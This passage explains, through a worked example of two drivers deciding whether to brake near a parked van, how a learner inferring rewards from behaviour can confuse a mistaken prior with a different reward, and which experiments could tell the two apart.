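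The two readings of the driver's long look show how a wrong prior can be mistaken for a different reward. Suppose that someone is behind 5% of the vans on this street. Anna knows this, and minds endangering a pedestrian five times as much as braking. Beth wrongly thinks the figure is 20%, and minds endangering a pedestrian only twice as much as braking. Both look for the same length of time, because the look is worth 0.2 units to each. Both brake if they see feet and drive on if they don't. A learner that assumes drivers know the true figure will infer H = 5 for both women, which is two and a half times Beth's true value.

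More passes like these won't separate them if their beliefs stay the same. A van whose underside is hidden might, because the drivers then have to decide without a useful look. Anna expects to lose 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 units by driving on, and Beth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Neither brakes if it costs a full unit. On an empty road where slowing down costs only 0.3, Beth slows down and Anna doesn't. By varying the cost of slowing down, an experimenter could find the point at which each driver changes her mind, which measures pH. Subtracting the value of the look leaves p:

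pH − p(H − 1) = p

For Anna this is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, and for Beth it is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Dividing pH by p gives H, so the inferred belief and reward are both correct.

This works only if the learner can work out the value of a look from its length, and if looking always tells the driver what she wanted to know. If she takes in what she looks at only a fraction q of the time, and knows this, the value of the look falls to q · p(H − 1), and the learner has to measure q separately.

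Changes over time could also help. If Beth learns from the vans she checks, her estimate will fall towards 5% and her looks will get shorter, while Anna's will stay the same. Or the researchers could ask each driver how often she expects to find someone behind a van, though her answer may not match the estimate that guides her driving.
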